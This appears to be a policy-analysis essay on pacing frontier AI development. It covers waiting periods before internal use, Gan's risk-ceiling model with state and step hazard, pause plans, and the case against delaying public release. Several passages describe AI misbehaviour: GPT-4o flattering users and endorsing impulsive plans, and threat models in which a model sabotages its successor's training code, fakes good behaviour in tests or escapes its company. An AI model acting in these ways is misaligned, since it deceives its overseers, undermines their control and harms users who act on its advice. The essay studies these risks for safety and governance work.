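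In an earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. None of the waits in the table adds that much time. Lifland doubts that even a year or two would be enough and thinks many years of slowdown are necessary, which would require an agreement with China. Their disagreement depends on how much protection a month of safety research provides, and neither side has the data to answer that.

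### What a two-week wait can reveal

If harms take a week on average to come to light, and the delays are exponentially distributed, a 14-day observation period reveals about 86% of them (1 − e^(−2)). If they take six months on average, it reveals about 7%. The table compares this period with longer waits. The nine-month wait comes from *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), which suggested that only models trained at least nine months earlier should do AI research.

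| Wait | Average lag of one week | One month | Six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 86% | 37% | 7% |
| 60 days | over 99.9% | 86% | 28% |
| 90 days | over 99.9% | 95% | 39% |
| Nine months | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 78% |

Suppose 20% of new models are harmful in some particular way. After two weeks with no sign of harm, the probability that a model is harmful falls to 3% if the harm takes one week on average to appear, but only to 19% if it takes six months.

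All these percentages assume that the model is already being used in ways that bring out the harm. Anthropic's waiting period excludes one important use, capabilities research. A model that would insert a flaw into its successor's training code has no chance to do so during that period, so only a test that imitates such research could catch it. If the tests elicit a quarter of such behaviour, the 86% falls to about 22%.

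The stricter rule proposed in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) makes this problem worse. A company would file a fingerprint of each new version with an auditor, then use that version only for safety testing for a fixed number of days, starting at ten and possibly rising to 90. This protects the company from a dangerous model during the wait, but it also removes the ordinary work in which unexpected faults appear. annawang would lengthen the wait as models improve, because some problems are hard to bring out quickly, such as those that involve long tasks, memory or many agents working together. The exponential formula is too optimistic for these problems, because a fault that appears only after a month of accumulated memory cannot appear in 14 days.

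Some faults do get discovered quickly. On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and finished the next day. The update made the model flatter users and endorse their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. According to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, which OpenAI published that May, it was clear by Sunday, April 27, that something was wrong. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, and the process took about a day.

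The lag from full rollout to recognition was therefore two or three days. Major releases, such as GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra in 2026, are months apart. With a two-month cycle, a three-day lag gives a lag ratio of 0.05, and late evidence is hardly a problem.

But a two-week wait might not have caught the fault. OpenAI's pre-release tests and a trial with a small number of users had looked good. A few expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery and went ahead. Use by the public confirmed the fault, and a wait before release would have postponed that use. The dates also mark only when OpenAI recognised the flattery. Any lasting effects on people who acted on the model's advice would have taken longer to appear.

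### A ceiling on risk and a deadline on delay

A regulator could limit the danger and let the wait last as long as necessary, instead of fixing its length. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues suggest capping the existential risk each company poses, for example at 1% a month, with outside assessors estimating the risk. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, asks whether a regulator can promise both such a ceiling and that development will not fall too far behind. Gan's ceiling applies to the hazard itself, unlike the adaptive speed limit discussed earlier, which caps how widely a firm may deploy a technology.

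In Gan's model, a laboratory divides its computing power among customers, capabilities research and safety research. Capability F rises from 0, when AI can fully automate software engineering, to 1, when AI outperforms top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. The hazard of an irreversible loss of human control is

$$\lambda=\big[h(F)+k(F)\,\dot F\big]\,e^{-S}.$$

The first term, h(F), is *state hazard*, the monthly danger of operating a model of capability F. The second is *step hazard*, the danger of advancing to a stronger model whose properties are still unknown. Step hazard depends on how fast capability rises, written Ḟ, but its total over the full increase in capability is the same at any speed. Slowing down therefore only adds months of state hazard, unless the laboratory uses the time to build up S, its stock of safety knowledge. Each increase of 0.69 in S halves both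 hazards.

Knowledge grows at the rate

$$\dot S = 0.086\,a\left(\tfrac12+\tfrac12\sqrt{\frac{s}{0.05}}\right),$$

where s is the share of computing power that goes to safety research, normally 5%. Because of the square root, devoting all computing power to safety speeds up learning only 2.7 times. The unknown number a is the productivity of safety research. A value of 1 means that a month of research at the normal share removes 8.3% of all later hazard. The regulator has to choose a rule before it knows a, and the rule has to work for every value it cannot rule out.

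At full speed, the climb takes 18 months. The regulator promises that no stage will come more than 12 months late, so the climb can take at most 30 months. It also promises to keep the three companies' combined hazard below 0.0492 a month, or about 1.6% a month each. Without any safety knowledge, the final model's state hazard would be 2.82 a month, or 57 times the ceiling, so research has to halve it 5.8 times. If a is 1 and all computing power goes to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months and all of them together take 17.2. If a is below 17.2/30, or 0.57, even 30 months is too short, and the regulator cannot keep both promises under any rule.

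### Learning first and then catching up

Gan shows that a simple plan, *learn-then-replay*, can keep both promises if a is at least 0.69. For the first 12 months, the laboratory spends all its computing power on safety research, so capability stays constant while computing power quadruples. Research speed depends on the amount of computing power, not the share, so the laboratory can then repeat the full-speed path with one eighth of its computing power instead of one half, reaching each stage exactly a year late. The other seven eighths go to safety research until the climb ends, and customers get nothing for 30 months.

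The plan leaves an 8% risk of catastrophe, compared with 75% at full speed, and gives up 13% of the value of five years of services. Gan also works out versions that give up less.

| Plan | Lowest a at which it keeps both promises | Risk of catastrophe | Five-year services lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | About 3.1 | 75% if a = 1 | 0% |
| Learn for 12 months, then all spare computing power to safety | 0.69 | 8% if a = 0.69, 2% if a = 1 | 13% |
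| Learn for 7.5 months, then 40% to safety and 39% to customers | 1 | 8% if a = 1 | 4.1% |
| Learn for 12 months, then the normal 5% to safety | 1.08 | 9% if a = 1 | 4.7% |

A company moving at full speed can keep both promises only if safety research is about three times as productive as in Gan's scenario. At that productivity, eighteen months at the normal share produces enough knowledge to keep the final hazard from exceeding the ceiling.

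The headline comparison uses different productivities for its two risks. By the model's formulas, full speed at a = 0.69 would have a risk of about 88%, so the comparison understates what the plan achieves. The 13% figure makes the loss to customers look smaller than it would feel, because it averages the first two and a half years, when they have no service, with the full service that follows. A regulator with good evidence that a is at least 1 could choose a plan with less than a third of the loss over five years. That difference gives a rough idea of the value of measuring a.

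### The judgements behind the 8%

Most of the scenario's key numbers are judgements by the AI Futures Project, including the 18-month climb, the 75% risk at full speed, and the year that a rival would need to catch up. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues describe their proposals as tentative and say they spent "the better part of a week" on them.

The value for productivity is the least well supported of these numbers. Nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe, so Gan infers it from an AI Futures Project forecast that a system of government-approved safety cases could cut the risk from 75% to about 40%. Gan treats that system as a 12-month pause at the start, during which computing power does not grow, and calculates how productive research would have to be to produce the same reduction. A different pause length would have given a different productivity.

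Gan adds assumptions about how fast computing power grows and how quickly returns to safety research diminish. The baseline also assumes that the danger ends when the climb ends and that knowledge gained on early models fully protects later ones. If half of that knowledge does not carry over, the plan needs 2.2 times the productivity that the necessary condition requires, compared with 1.21 times in the baseline.

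Many people would start from a lower risk than 75%, and surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites report medians of 5% to 10%. Gan finds that a lower starting risk leaves the minimum productivity unchanged, but only because the ceiling falls in proportion. If the starting risk were 10% and the regulator kept the ceiling at 0.0492, the final model's state hazard would be 4.4 times the ceiling instead of 57 times. With everything else the same, the minimum productivity would drop from 0.57 to about 0.21.

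Applying the ceiling also requires knowing the hazard. By the rule used earlier for rare incidents, assessors would need about 183 months (15 years) without a catastrophe to conclude with 95% confidence that one company's hazard was below 1.6% a month, and longer if catastrophes take time to surface. They would therefore have to infer the hazard from tests and other early signals, but nobody has observed how these signals relate to a loss of control. Gan acknowledges that the model idealises both measurement and enforcement.

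A ceiling also limits the total risk less than it may seem to. A hazard of 0.0492 a month for 30 months adds up to a 77% risk. The plans in the table carry much less risk because their hazard is far below the ceiling most of the time. Gan suggests that a budget for the total hazard would limit the risk more directly.

### Anthropic's delays in Gan's model

Gan gives a formula for the effect of a pause of δ months after which the laboratory resumes the same path. It changes the total hazard by

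$$\Delta H=-\,\frac{1-e^{-m\delta}}{m}\,\big(mA-w\big),$$

where m is the knowledge gained per month of the pause, A the total hazard still ahead, and w the monthly state hazard at the start of the pause. The pause helps if mA is greater than w, which means that the research protects against more future hazard than the wait adds.

If every leading laboratory stopped capabilities research for six weeks at the start of the climb and moved the computing power to safety, m would be 0.186, A would be 1.386 and w would be 0.002, and the risk of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 66%. A pause of two and a half days, the delay that the AI Futures Project attributes to Anthropic's six weeks, would lower it only to 74.5%. This probably understates the benefit of Anthropic's pause, because its extra safety work lasts for the whole six weeks, however short the delay to its capabilities. Constantin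 (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that over 100 staff are moving to safety work. If they achieve a lot, the pause could reduce risk by far more than the estimate based on two and a half days.

In the scenario, such a pause stops being worthwhile after month 16.7 of the 18. By then, the current model is already very dangerous and little of the climb remains. A pause earlier in the climb gives more protection unless stronger models make safety research much more productive and knowledge gained early fades.

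The 14-day wait resembles another rule that Gan studies, which lets researchers use only models from some months earlier. This rule slows research most towards the end of the climb, where state hazard is highest. A 21-month lag would raise the risk by 16.8 percentage points if safety research achieved nothing. In ten versions of the model where safety research does help, with the lag adjusted for each, the rule's effect ranges from raising the risk by 12 points to lowering it by 36. A pause that moves computing power to safety lowers the risk in all ten, by 21 to 68 points. Fourteen days is too short to do much harm or good, but a regulator that extended the wait to several months would have good reason to require safety research during it.

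Gan's distinction also separates limits on speed from limits on capability. On the day of Amodei's essay, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", as Reece reports. State hazard continues under both kinds of limit, but a limit on capability prevents the step hazard of going further while it lasts, whereas a limit on speed only spreads that hazard over a longer time.

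### The case against delaying public release

Anthropic's 14-day wait restricts the company's own use of a new model. Many other safety measures postpone public release while the company keeps using the model. *Beware delaying public deployment* (2026), a post on a blog connected with the AI Futures Project, argues that such delays may do more harm than good. One of its examples is Claude Mythos, which Anthropic had used internally since February 24, 2026 and had still not released to the public four months later.

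The post argues that the better time to intervene is before a company starts using a model internally for AI research. If that model has harmful aims, it can pass them on to the more capable successor it helps build. A catastrophe might happen only after the successor's public release, but by then it may be too late to prevent it. The successor might be able to fake good behaviour in tests or escape from the company, and competition would push the company to release it anyway. A delay in public release comes after the research has begun, and it keeps outsiders from studying the model, defending against it or seeing how far AI has advanced. The post considers release to a few selected partners a poor substitute for public release.

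Such a delay raises the lag ratio unless development also slows. In the opening case, with a six-month lag and a two-month cycle, evidence about a model arrives after the company has replaced it three times. If the company first withholds each model from the public for four months, as Anthropic did with Mythos, the evidence arrives after five replacements. Slowing internal development to one model every four months would lower the ratio to 2.5. The post therefore recommends delaying public release only if the company also slows development and internal use.

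The post lists serious objections to its own argument. Public release gives criminals access to the model, and delay probably reduces that risk in the short term. Release also lets rivals use the model for their own research or train on its outputs, which may be the biggest drawback, according to the post. The post presents its conclusion that release is usually better as tentative, and it rates Mythos itself as unlikely to cause a global catastrophe. If Mythos were that dangerous, four months of internal testing would look much more reasonable.

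The case for delay is strongest when outsiders would cause the harm, the harm is irreversible, and the company can learn about it or build defences without releasing the model. Help with making biological weapons fits this description. A laboratory can test for it, and a company can use the time to train its model to refuse such requests. Delaying the release then works like the *lab learning* described earlier, and little is lost if the public has to wait.

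The case against delay is strongest when the danger comes from the company's own use of the model, evidence comes mainly from public use, and a delay would not slow internal research. Flattery in GPT-4o met the second condition, since public use revealed what testing had missed. When all three conditions hold, learning by doing would favour an early release if the company can withdraw the model and is willing to act on what it learns. The argument from learning is much weaker where harms take years to appear, because releasing a few months earlier brings little useful evidence.

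A single model can meet both sets of conditions, because it may be able to help criminals and also corrupt its successor. For models that can do nearly all AI research, the post suggests a different order, in which the company releases them publicly before using them for its own research. Anthropic's 14-day rule allows this, since it restricts only capabilities research. If customers used the model during those two weeks, faults with short lags would have a real chance to appear before the model influenced its successor. However, rivals could start using it for their research first, a disadvantage that neither Gan's fixed deadline nor the other models with a single decision-maker can measure.
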